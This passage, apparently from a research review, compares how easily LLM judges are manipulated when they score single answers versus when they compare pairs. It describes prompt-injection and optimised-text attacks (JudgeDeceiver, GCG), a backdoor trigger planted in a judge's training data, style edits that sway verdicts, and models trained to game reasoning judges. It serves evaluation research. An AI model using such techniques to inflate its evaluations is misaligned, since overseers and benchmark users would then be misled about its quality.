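Tampering with the judge itself also defeats both formats. With full control of the training data, Tong and colleagues used a rare-word trigger to get the top score from a scoring judge 93.8% of the time and a win from a comparing judge 95.0% of the time.

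### Attacks built for comparison

Raina and colleagues' search for phrases that manipulate pairwise comparisons worked poorly, which left open whether a better attack would succeed. By the time they presented their results, *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced one, called JudgeDeceiver. It uses a model's gradients to find text that makes the judge choose the attacker's answer from a set of candidates.

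Al Masoud and colleagues put JudgeDeceiver's success rate at 89% to 99%. They also note that it is designed to work wherever the attacked answer appears among the candidates, so order swapping alone would be a weak defence. Shi and colleagues found it much more effective than handwritten injections, and none of the three detection methods they tried, two of them based on perplexity, was enough to stop it. But the attacker needs a model whose internals they can inspect, and many submitters won't have that access to the judge they face.

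Later tests of JudgeDeceiver gave weaker and more mixed results. Yang and colleagues compared it with BITE on three judges of about 8 billion parameters. After 25 optimisation steps, it had no effect on any of them. After 600 steps, it raised the average verdict by 1.000 on Llama-3-8B and by 2.000 on Qwen3-8B, slightly more than BITE's 1.905 on Qwen3-8B. It never affected the third judge, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. Yang and colleagues explain that the attack targets the first words of the judge's output, and a reasoning model begins with its reasoning instead of the verdict. BITE still raised this judge's verdict by 1.997, so reasoning did not protect it from manipulation in general.

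The clearest measurements on comparison alone come from Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, added text to one answer in each pair and counted how often the verdict flipped in its favour. Their two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B, are small, and the results for them were nearly identical:

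| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled text from a successful attack | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Fixed, handwritten instruction | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised to improve the judge's explanation | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised to change the verdict directly | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The experiment is careful in one respect, because it includes random and shuffled text as controls. Adding random text to an answer did almost nothing, and a successful attack lost most of its effect when its words were shuffled. The table also shows how much a conclusion about comparison depends on the attacker's effort. Handwritten instructions made the judges fail about 5% of the time, so a researcher who tried nothing else might have called the format robust. Optimised attacks made the same judges fail six times as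 often.

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the same optimiser that barely improved Raina and colleagues' comparison phrases and ruined their scoring phrases. The results may differ because the objective here includes the rival answer, whereas Raina and colleagues needed one phrase that would work against any rival. A student or benchmark entrant usually can't see the competing answer, so 31% to 32% may overstate what they could achieve against these judges.

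The researchers also always placed the attacked answer second, and they acknowledge that they didn't explore the effect of swapping the order. Some of the flips might vanish if the attacked answer came first, and the stricter form of order swapping would count those cases as ties.

JudgeDeceiver's rate of 23% to 24% in this experiment is also far below the 89% to 99% that Al Masoud and colleagues give. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot describe it as a source of universal templates that don't need to be re-optimised for each case, and using it that way may have weakened the attack. The judges and data may also have contributed to the lower rate.

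Search engines that use language models to rank documents face a similar problem. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a ranker first chooses between clean passages, and the attacker then adds an instruction to a passage that lost. Because the passage had already lost, a successful attack always changes the outcome. Injected instructions can promote a passage whether the ranker is given pairs, small sets or longer lists.

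### Attacks on scores alone

Recent studies of scoring strongly suggest that injected instructions still work, including on newer models. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tested three attacks on automatic graders of student work and found an average success rate of 56.9% over five grading models and four datasets. Even Claude was vulnerable to the most effective one, a many-shot attack, which gives the judge a long series of examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

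A second attack in the same study, in which a language model refined its attempts using the grader's feedback, was less successful. The researchers noted that the attacking model couldn't learn from a score alone why an attempt had failed. It would learn even less from a pairwise judge that returns only a letter. Some failed searches for attacks on pairwise judges may therefore reflect poor feedback rather than sound judgement, although BITE succeeded using only verdicts.

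Attack success also varies widely within the scoring format. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested injections against AI reviewers of research papers and found that the wording of the instruction had the largest effect. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest wording came close to deciding the outcome, while weaker wordings had much less effect. The instruction's placement in the paper also mattered a lot, but repeating it didn't reliably help. Some injections softened the written criticism instead of raising the score, an effect that can't be detected from scores alone.

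Some scoring judges resist the standard attacks. Six that Li and colleagues tried on PAI-Judge, a commercial scoring service from Alibaba Cloud, caused only minor changes in the one case they examined. Adding long stretches of irrelevant text to an optimised answer did change the score, but erratically. The standard service's overall score for the same flawed answer ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10 as the length changed, and the Plus version's score sometimes fell to about 1. We can't tell from this single example how often the service fails.

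BITE had uneven results on an automated paper-review benchmark too. DeepSeek-R1's average score rose from 5.67 to 7.63, but o3-mini's rose only from 7.43 to 7.67. Scores that start high have less room to rise, so a small increase is weak evidence that a judge resists manipulation.

### A recommendation without a separate test

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, recommend comparison over scoring and write that their results confirm the earlier finding by Raina and colleagues. This looks like independent support. The study is fairly large, covering four attacks, four tasks and five judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Its best attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time.

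None of its tables separates scoring from comparison, however. An attack counts as successful if it changes a score by at least two points or changes a comparative verdict, and the published success rates combine the two. Readers can't work out the difference between formats from the breakdowns by judge, task and defence.

The closest comparison of formats is a table of how often the attacks changed the judge's verdict. Those rates are lower than the overall success rates, but this doesn't show which format is weaker. A changed verdict is one of the two ways to succeed, so the overall rate should be at least as high in either case. Against Gemma-3-27B, for instance, the strongest attack succeeded 72.3% of the time and changed the verdict 53.7% of the time.

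Every example attack that Maloyan and Namiot print tells the judge to give a top score, which makes little sense when the judge is choosing between two answers. If they used the same instructions on judges that compare answers, a lower success rate would show only that the attack didn't fit the task.

The recommendation may still be right, but Maloyan and Namiot support it by citing Raina and colleagues, not with a new measurement. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) has since repeated the 73.8% figure in a breakdown by judge model. In a count of papers that favour comparison, this line of work adds only another citation of the 2024 result.

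Maloyan and Namiot's advice on format is based on the earlier work. They have stronger evidence for a different defence, whose effect they measured directly. When seven models with different architectures voted, the success rate of their attacks fell to between 10.2% and 19.3%.

### Results by study

Definitions of success differ between studies, and sometimes between formats within a study, so the percentages below don't support a ranking of attacks.

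| Study | Judges | Attack type | Formats tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (RobustJudge) | Four open models | Combined injected instructions, machine translation | Both | 94.55% success under scoring, 51.06% under comparison |
| *Turning Bias into Bugs* (BITE) | Five models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | Style edits chosen by trial and error, Arena-Hard-Auto | Both | 94.1–95.8% under scoring, 76.9–79.4% under comparison |
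| Zheng, Pang and colleagues (null model) | The benchmarks' own judges | One fixed, irrelevant reply | Both, on different benchmarks | 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Tong and colleagues (BadJudge) | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Trigger planted in the judge's training data | Both | Top score 93.8% of the time, preferred 95.0% of the time |
| Shi, Yuan and colleagues (JudgeDeceiver) | Models with accessible internals | Optimised injected text | Comparison | 89–99% in the original work, 23–24% in a later test on two small judges |
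| Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot | Qwen2.5-3B, Falcon3-3B | Handwritten and optimised injected text | Comparison | About 5% for handwritten text, 15–17% and 31–32% for two optimised attacks |
| *Important You should give me full credits!* | Five grading models | Injected instructions | Scoring | 56.9% on average |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Injected instructions | Results pooled | Up to 73.8%, with no separate figures for each format |

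## When is pairwise comparison easier to manipulate?

Changes of style can reverse the usual pattern. In two studies, a confident tone, extra detail and similar surface appeal misled judges more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each one alone. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote ordinary answers in a new tone, while *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) used answers that look good but ignore part of the request. Neither study used injected instructions or strings of odd words. An earlier version of *The Comparative Trap* appeared in June 2024, five months before Raina and colleagues presented their phrases and the opposite finding at EMNLP.

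### A new tone for the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues tested four open-weight judges, a small and a large model from each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They took pairs of answers that older chatbots had given to the 80 questions in MT-Bench and recorded which answer each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to sound assertive, wordy or flattering, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The researchers counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. They ran the test once with direct comparisons, showing each pair in both orders, and once with the judge scoring each answer separately.

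o3-mini had instructions to change only the tone and leave any mistakes in place. In one maths problem, the original answer is that 15 people got on a bus at the terminal, but the correct number is 38. The assertive version presents 15 as indisputable, while the flattering version opens with thanks to the user for an interesting problem and then gives the same wrong number.

Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and score-based preferences in about 9%. The gap was similar for all four judges. (The tie columns come from a separate test with equally good answers.)

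| Judge | Flips, scoring | Flips, comparison | Ties, scoring | Ties, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Larger judges were not reliably harder to manipulate. In pairwise comparisons, the larger Llama judge changed its verdict more often than the smaller one. An assertive tone changed the larger judge's verdict in 42.5% of cases, the highest rate in the experiment.

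The three styles had almost identical effects, even though the edits read very differently. Averaged over the judges, comparisons flipped 35.5% of the time for an assertive tone, 35.2% for wordiness and 34.9% for flattery. Much of the effect may have come simply from having o3-mini rewrite the answer, since it probably writes better than some of the chatbots that wrote the originals. A neutral rewrite, with no instruction about tone, would have tested this, but Tripathi and colleagues didn't include one.

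### Answers of equal quality

MT-Bench answers are open-ended, so a flip shows only that the judge changed its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues built a test with a known right verdict, using 400 prompts made from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a simple program can check. Each prompt has a question and three formatting rules, such as using bullet points or including specific keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it in each style. The judges were to assess only whether the answers followed the rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

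Absolute scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but pairwise comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties. In the comparisons, the judges tended to prefer the rewritten answers. An assertive tone worked best on the larger judges, while the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

The answers may not have been as equal as intended. In an example about the Arctic, one rule asks for more than five capitalised words. The original answer has nine and the assertive version has 22, so a judge could consider the assertive version more thorough. The high tie rate for scores also depends on rounding. Tripathi and colleagues calculated expected scores, which almost never match exactly, so they presumably rounded them before counting ties. If they also rounded before counting flips, the rounding hid some small score changes.

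### Broken rules and a leaderboard

In the next test, one answer was objectively worse. GPT-4 wrote extra answers that broke one, two or all three of the rules, along with assertive versions of each. The two larger judges had to identify the answer that followed every rule. Without the assertive tone, they could do this in both formats, especially when the other answer broke more rules. When the worse answer sounded assertive, pairwise comparison became much less accurate, mainly when that answer broke only one or two rules. Scoring accuracy barely changed. This is stronger evidence than the flips on MT-Bench, because here the judges chose answers that followed fewer of the instructions they were supposed to check.

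Tripathi and colleagues also tried to move weak chatbots up a leaderboard. They turned the judges' preferences on MT-Bench into Elo ratings, and made one leaderboard from comparisons and another from scores. Then they had a language model make the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and recalculated the ratings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose considerably on the comparison leaderboard. The lowest-ranked chatbots on the scoring leaderboard moved less.

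But the scoring leaderboard placed GPT-4 in its bottom three, with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, although GPT-4 was among the strongest of the six chatbots. The scores seem to have separated good chatbots from bad ones poorly, even if the ranking was stable. The two leaderboards also had different chatbots at the bottom, so the difference in the sizes of their shifts may not be due to the format alone.

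### A benchmark built to mislead

Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because they had used them to write and edit the answers. Jeong and colleagues tested five judges in both formats. Four were closed OpenAI models, so the reversal isn't confined to open-weight judges.

For ordinary answers, Jeong and colleagues used 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench. Four of the five LLM judges agreed with people more often when comparing answers than when scoring them. GPT-4, for example, agreed 67.9% of the time when comparing and 54.6% when scoring. Llama-3.1-8B did better when scoring. Scoring may have done worse here because whole-number scores produced ties, but comparison also did better on a second set of ordinary answers, for which the researchers used expected scores.

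The misleading answers came from 319 pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following. In each pair, one answer does what the user asked, and the other looks polished but doesn't. Scoring was more accurate than pairwise comparison for every judge that was tested in both formats. The last column shows a combined method called PRePair.

| Judge | Scoring | Comparison | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
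| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | 40.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

When comparing answers, GPT-3.5 did much worse than chance. It seems to have preferred the wrong answers because they were polished. Position bias is unlikely to explain the result, because a judge that always picks the first answer should be right about half the time. But Jeong and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the answers, so position may have affected some individual verdicts.

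Scoring was more accurate than pairwise comparison by 16.3 percentage points with GPT-3.5, but by only 1.9 points with GPT-4o, or six of the 319 adversarial pairs. In two of LLMBar's four adversarial categories, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it compared answers than when it scored them. On 100 ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, the two formats were almost equally accurate for both judges. The format made a large difference only when the judge was weak and the worse answer looked better.

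In two examples, GPT-3.5 preferred a polished answer that did not do what the user asked. One user asks for a persuasive argument for new animal welfare laws. The wrong answer is a long, well-organised essay about environmental protection laws, and the right one is a single paragraph about animals. GPT-3.5 listed the essay's failure to address animal welfare as a weakness but still chose the essay. Another user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 preferred a broad list of applications to a description of one robot vacuum cleaner, praising the list for its coverage.

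The judge often picked the wrong answer even when its explanation accurately described that answer's weaknesses. Two of the researchers read the explanations for 100 incorrect verdicts and found this in 64 of them. Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't reliably improve accuracy. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9% to 83.1% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 63.0%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's by about 2 points.

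### Analysing each answer before comparing them

PRePair, the method Jeong and colleagues propose, has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. In each of two calls, the judge gets the instruction and one of the answers and writes a short critique pointing out any serious failings. In a final call, it gets both answers with their critiques and picks the better answer. This takes more computation than a plain comparison, but an operator ranking many answers can save each critique and reuse it.

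In the animal welfare example, such a critique would address only whether the essay answers the request. The judge would not see a shorter response that makes the essay look impressive by comparison.

Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improved accuracy on the adversarial pairs by an average of 24.48% across six judges. That figure is an average of relative gains, so GPT-3.5's rise from 36.05% to 54.23% counts as a gain of about 50%. The average gain in percentage points is about 11.1, but Llama-3.1-8B gained 22 points and GPT-4o gained only 0.3.

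A control experiment suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping the answers apart. The six judges wrote the same two critiques in the same layout, but with both answers in view. Their average accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.6%, compared with 70.6% for the full method. So about 3 of the 11 points came from writing critiques in that layout, and the other 8 from hiding the rival answer during each critique. GPT-4o did equally well whether or not the rival answer was hidden.

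On the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, PRePair lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1% and GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3%, but barely changed GPT-4o's. On the adversarial pairs, plain scoring still did slightly better than PRePair for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. PRePair looks most useful when a weaker judge has to compare answers and some are likely to be misleading.

### How a small difference decides the verdict

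Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison exaggerates small differences. When two answers are nearly equal, style may be the most visible difference a judge can use to pick a winner. Suppose both answers deserve 6.2 out of 7, but a confident tone makes the second seem 0.2 points better. A comparing judge picks the second answer, and its verdict looks as decisive as it would if the gap were 3 points. A scoring judge that rounds to whole numbers gives both answers a 6.

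A small boost to an answer's apparent quality matters most when the two answers are close in quality, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This fits the test in which answers broke rules, where an assertive tone did the most damage when the worse answer broke only one or two. The explanation can hold even when judges aren't forced to pick a winner, since these judges could have called a tie but rarely did.

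Rounding can't be the whole explanation. A judge that gives expected scores would rate the two answers at 6.2 and 6.4, so it would also favour the confident one. Jeong and colleagues used expected scores on LLMBar, and scoring still did better than pairwise comparison. Seeing both answers together must sometimes increase the boost an answer gets from its style.

Jeong and colleagues compare this to a job interview for a research engineer, where an interviewer choosing between two candidates may pick the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills. Jeong and colleagues also cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people facing complex choices relied on a few superficial features. It is uncertain whether language models fail for the same reason, but the PRePair control fits this explanation, because most judges wrote more useful critiques when given only one answer.

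More recently, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) supports the claim that judges pick winners on little evidence. The study had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times in each format. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet on about half the questions, the judges gave the same verdict almost every time when comparing the answers. But the study added no distractors, so it doesn't show that those verdicts were wrong.

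A judge that picks a winner between two answers it scored equally may be detecting a real difference in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. Its scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and its comparisons tied in only 3.9%. Among the pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. But the sensitivity that lets comparison find small differences in quality also lets it react to small differences in style, and an operator can't easily keep the benefit without the weakness.

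### Newer judges

No one seems to have repeated Tripathi and colleagues' flip test on current text judges in both formats. The closest later experiment, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges of speech recordings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with comparisons in both orders. When the researchers made a recording 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five judges that could compare recordings favoured the louder one, with an average preference of 57.8%. The same change had little consistent effect on scores. One judge that preferred the louder recordings in comparisons gave both versions identical scores.

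People also preferred the louder recordings (61.2%), so this bias resembles a human one. Judges and people differed more clearly in a second test, where Huo and colleagues paired plainly worded sentences with richer ones that meant the same. Judges making pairwise comparisons preferred the richer version 70.7% of the time and human listeners 54.7%, while scores showed no consistent advantage for either version. But another aspect of style, the speaker's emotional delivery, significantly changed the scores from four of the five judges that could give them.

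Tests of current text judges mostly use only pairwise comparison, and they suggest that wordiness now influences judges much less than it used to. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. Formatting may still matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and notes that the effect of length differs between model families.

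Some newer judges penalise padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same comparisons on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They re-sent the original prompts to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, then subtracted that rate from the effect of each edit. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. GPT-3.5 favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 judges were less likely to choose a better answer when it was padded.

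Emotional wording and invented citations still affected the 2026 judges about as much as the older ones. Across the tests of padding and emotional tone, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on factual questions fell from 94% to 77%. This drop doesn't show how much an attacker could gain, because many of the edits were to the better answer, and an attacker can edit only their own. Padding an answer would probably hurt an attacker's chances with these judges. The emotional rewrites may also have made some answers less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to mark them down.

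Smaller judges still often choose LLMBar's misleading answers, even after training for the task. In *VERA* (2026), a new training method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge from 59.6% to 65.0%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter judge from 57.1% to 70.2%. These figures average over both answer orders, so they are more reliable in that respect than Jeong and colleagues' results. Even the improved accuracies are well below the 85.9% that GPT-4o reached in 2024 without special training.

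Reasoning before the verdict may introduce new weaknesses. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases imitating reflection, for example by pausing to think again, significantly influenced the verdicts of reasoning models. Tripathi and colleagues tested only three styles, none of which resembles imitated reflection. An attacker targeting a modern judge could try many more styles.

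Such an attacker would also keep adjusting an answer in response to the judge's verdicts, which neither study tested. Tripathi and colleagues gave each losing answer one rewrite in each style, and the LLMBar answers were fixed in advance. *Turning Bias into Bugs* tested repeated adjustment and found scoring easier to manipulate. Models can also adapt to a judge through training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that gamed the evaluation, whether the judges scored or compared. The evidence that comparison is easier to manipulate therefore applies best to single changes of style, made without feedback, in answers that were already close or that a weak judge had to evaluate.

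## How much of the gap comes from the way success is counted?

Scoring failed 94% of the time in RobustJudge and 9% of the time in Tripathi and colleagues' flip test. RobustJudge attacked by injecting instructions, while Tripathi and colleagues changed the tone. But the studies also defined failure differently, and that alone could explain much of the gap.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. The paper is about jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules), but the same problem arises with attacks on LLM judges. It gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't make the comparison valid, because the two rates measure different things.

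### What RobustJudge counts

For scoring, Li and colleagues calculate a quality-adjusted rise for each attacked answer:

adjusted rise = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (quality after − quality before).

The attack succeeds if the result is above zero. For translations, the quality figure is the BLEURT score, an automatic rating from 0 to 1 of how closely a text matches the reference. The adjustment is meant, sensibly, to avoid crediting an attack for a higher score that the edited answer deserves.

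However, an attack can succeed under this rule without raising the score. Suppose the judge gives a translation 4 out of 10 both before and after the attack, while the injected text lowers its BLEURT rating from 0.60 to 0.55. The adjusted rise is 0.05, so the attack counts as a success. Few readers would call this score inflation, although the judge arguably should have lowered the score.

The quality measures are also sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues checked their automatic measure of code quality against human ratings. In 113 of the pairs, the attack had left the main code intact and people saw no change in quality, but the automatic measure registered a change in 26 of them. Any false drop in quality makes an attack look more successful.

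An attack has to achieve much more to count as a success in pairwise comparison, because the judge must choose the attacked answer over the good reference answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score may not change a decision, but readers may still compare their two headline rates directly.

Suppose a judge scores a poor answer at 4 and would score a reference answer at 8. An attack that raises the poor answer's score to 6 without changing its quality counts as a success under absolute scoring. But the reference still has the higher score, and a pairwise judge whose opinions of the two answers matched these scores would still choose it.

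The Bradley–Terry formula shows how large this difference can be. If one point of score equals one unit of hidden quality, narrowing the gap from four points to two raises the poor answer's chance of winning from σ(−4) = 1.8% to σ(−2) = 11.9%. Over many such pairs, RobustJudge's rules would give the attack a success rate of 100% under scoring and about 12% under comparison, even though it affected the judge equally in both formats. The attack would have to close the whole four-point gap to reach 50% under comparison.

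The gap between 94% and 51% doesn't by itself show that comparison resists the attack better. The attack could even have a large effect on comparison that these figures don't reflect. The importance of how success is defined depends on how far the scores moved. One attack on gpt-oss-120B produced an average adjusted rise of nearly the whole scale, so most of those answers would probably match or beat the reference under any definition. The average rise with GPT-5 was far smaller, and part of it could come from a fall in measured quality, so many of the successes against GPT-5 might not have changed a ranking.

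*Turning Bias into Bugs* has a similar mismatch. A one-point gain counts as success under scoring, while comparison requires a better result against GPT-4o's answer. The attacker also gets 25 tries, so some successes could be luck. If an unchanged answer scored a point higher by chance in one of every 20 re-runs, at least one of 25 re-runs would beat the original score 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵). Luck can help under comparison too, but probably less when the rival answer is clearly better.

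The definition of success can vary even within a single format. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests reward models and search models that give each text a score. Swapping words in a rejected answer counts as a successful attack only if that answer then outscores the preferred one, while inserting an unrelated sentence into a preferred answer counts as successful if the score rises at all.

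### Errors the judge would make anyway

RobustJudge's comparison rate has a flaw that works in the other direction, because it includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack. A judge that always picks the first answer fails to choose the reference in one of the two orders, so its failure rate would be 50% without any attack, almost the same as the headline 51%.

The judges in RobustJudge were probably much better than that at comparing translations. With the Arena-Hard prompt, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the attacked translation in at most 2.5% of cases under any of three attacks. Unless the attacks backfired, it would rarely have preferred the same translation without the attack either. On maths questions, however, the failure rate averaged over three attacks ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B, and a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong solution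 even without an attack.

LLM judges can have high error rates even when nobody is attacking them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests judges without an attack and converts their scores from 1 to 5 into preferences. Across five sets of human-labelled pairs, the preferences of 11 open models agreed with the labels 67.8% of the time on average, and those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed 80.0% of the time. An experimenter who attacked these judges and reported their total error rate would attribute many ordinary mistakes to the attack.

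*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, calculates the success rate only over images that the classifier identified correctly before the attack. The same correction can be applied to an LLM judge. Suppose a judge chooses the worse answer in 20 of 100 clean pairs and in 35 of the same pairs after an attack. The raw failure rate is 35%, but the attack added only 15 net errors. If it corrected none of the judge's earlier errors, it succeeded in 15 of the 80 pairs that the judge originally got right, or about 19%.

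Random variation needs a similar correction. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair of answers differed from the most common verdict for that pair. Some of this was position bias, because the order of the answers varied at random. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to reproduce the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

An experimenter who judges each pair once before an edit and once after it will therefore record some flips that the edit didn't cause. Editing only the losing answers makes this worse, because some of them lost by chance and would have won a second run. Chance flips probably explain little of the 35% flip rate in Tripathi and colleagues' test, which calculated verdicts from the judge's probabilities with the answers in both orders. They matter more in studies that use a single sampled verdict.

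### When a small edit becomes a flip

Tripathi and colleagues count flips in both formats, which is fairer than setting score rises against lost pairwise comparisons. But the 9% flip rate under scoring doesn't show how far the scores moved. If an edit raises an answer from 3 to 5 and its rival has a 6, the rival still wins, so there is no flip. RobustJudge would count the same rise as a success if the answer's quality hadn't changed.

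Rounding can also hide flips. Suppose two answers would score 5.6 and 5.8 on a 7-point scale, and a more assertive tone raises the first to 5.9. A judge that names the better answer now switches to the edited one. Comparing expected scores also shows the flip, because 5.9 is higher than 5.8. But if the experimenter rounds to whole numbers, both answers score 6 before and after the edit, so the flip disappears and the whole difference between the formats comes from rounding.

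Recording only the likelier winner, rather than the probabilities, also makes a small change look like a complete reversal. If one point again equals one unit of quality, the edited answer's chance of winning rises from 45.0% to 52.5%. That gain of 7.5 percentage points counts as a flip because it changes which answer is likelier to win.

Rounding can also exaggerate the effect of an edit. If scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, a rise of 0.3 crosses a rounding boundary about three times in ten, and each time the rounded score rises by a full point. If the answer was tied with another, it now wins. Whether that counts as a flip depends on the tie rule, since neither answer in a tied pair was losing before the edit.

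Whether a finer scale reduces ties depends on how the experimenter derives a score from the judge's output. Wang and colleagues compared a 9-point scale with a 99-point one. When they rounded the expected scores, the finer scale cut ties from 16% of pairs to 3% with GPT-4o, and from 26% to 7% with Llama-3.1-8B. When they used GPT-4o's most likely score instead, ties rose slightly, from 17% to 20%.

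The judge's instructions also affect how often it calls a tie. Landesberg found that GPT-5 tied far more often when scoring than when comparing, even though it could give any whole number from 0 to 100. But the comparison prompt prohibited ties unless the answers were truly indistinguishable, and the scoring prompt had no equivalent instruction, so the difference doesn't come from the format alone.

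In pairwise comparison, the tie rate also depends on how the experimenter combines results from the two answer orders. Wang and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B choose either answer or a tie on RewardBench, a standard set of labelled pairs. The same judge's accuracy was 56.7% when they turned each order into a verdict and then combined the verdicts, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. Since the method of combining the orders changed accuracy by 16 points, it could plausibly change a flip rate by a similar amount.

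But rounding and ties can't explain all of Tripathi and colleagues' findings. In their test with broken formatting rules, a tied score would presumably count as an error, so coarse scores should have put scoring at a disadvantage. Scoring still held up better than comparison, so at least that part of the gap seems to reflect a real difference between the two methods.

### Close and distant rivals

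The table shows how quickly an edit's chance of changing the winner falls as the rival's lead grows. It assumes the edit adds one unit to an answer's apparent quality, and the chances of winning come from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| How far the answer trails | Chance of winning, before → after | Does the likelier winner change? | Does the answer's own score rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% → 62.2% | Yes | Yes |
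| 1.5 | 18.2% → 37.8% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4.7% → 11.9% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.7% → 1.8% | No | Yes |

A very small edit raises the probability of winning by roughly p(1 − p) times the size of the edit, where p is the probability of winning beforehand. The gain is 0.25 per unit when the answers are equal and about 0.018 per unit when one trails by 4, so the same small edit is about 14 times as effective when the answers are equal.

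A judge that compares answers therefore looks robust on RobustJudge's lopsided pairs and easy to manipulate on the evenly matched pairs in some of Tripathi and colleagues' tests. Both kinds of pair occur in practice. A benchmark of leading models will include many evenly matched pairs, while a nonsense entry is usually compared with a much better answer.

When two responses are closely matched, the preference between them flips more easily, whether it is derived from scores or from direct comparison. If studies count flips in both formats, closely matched pairs will therefore raise both flip rates. The distortion is greatest when a study counts any increase in score as a successful manipulation under scoring but requires the winner to change under comparison.

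### Ranks as a common measure

Raina and colleagues avoid that mismatch by using ranks for both formats, but ranks exaggerate small changes when the original scores are close together. When FlanT5-XL scored the consistency of summaries, one added word raised the average score only from 3.88 to 4.13 on a 5-point scale, but it improved the average rank from 8.50 to 3.51.

Llama-2 is a more extreme case. Four words raised its average consistency score from 2.37 to 2.38, which hardly anyone looking at the scores would worry about, but the average rank improved to 7.82. This is a slightly bigger improvement than the main comparison phrase achieved on FlanT5-XL, where the rank reached 7.96.

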